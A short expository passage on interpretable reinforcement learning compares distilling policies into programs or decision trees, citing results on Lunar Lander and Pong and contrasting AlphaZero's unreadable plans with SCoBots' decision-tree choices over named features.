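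Translating a whole policy into a short program is safer, because the program can be run and scored. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) found that programs for Lunar Lander could be simplified up to a point without lowering the score. The best compromise between simplicity and score was a small neural network on Lunar Lander and a decision tree on Pong, so we can't recommend a single format.

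The two approaches are closer than they sound, because much depends on where in the system the named features sit. AlphaZero receives the board as named pieces on squares, yet it still developed plans that surprised world champions, and the named inputs didn't make those plans readable. The SCoBots are readable because a decision tree chooses actions from the named features. If a large network chose them instead, a researcher would know which features went into the decision but would still have to find out how the network used them.
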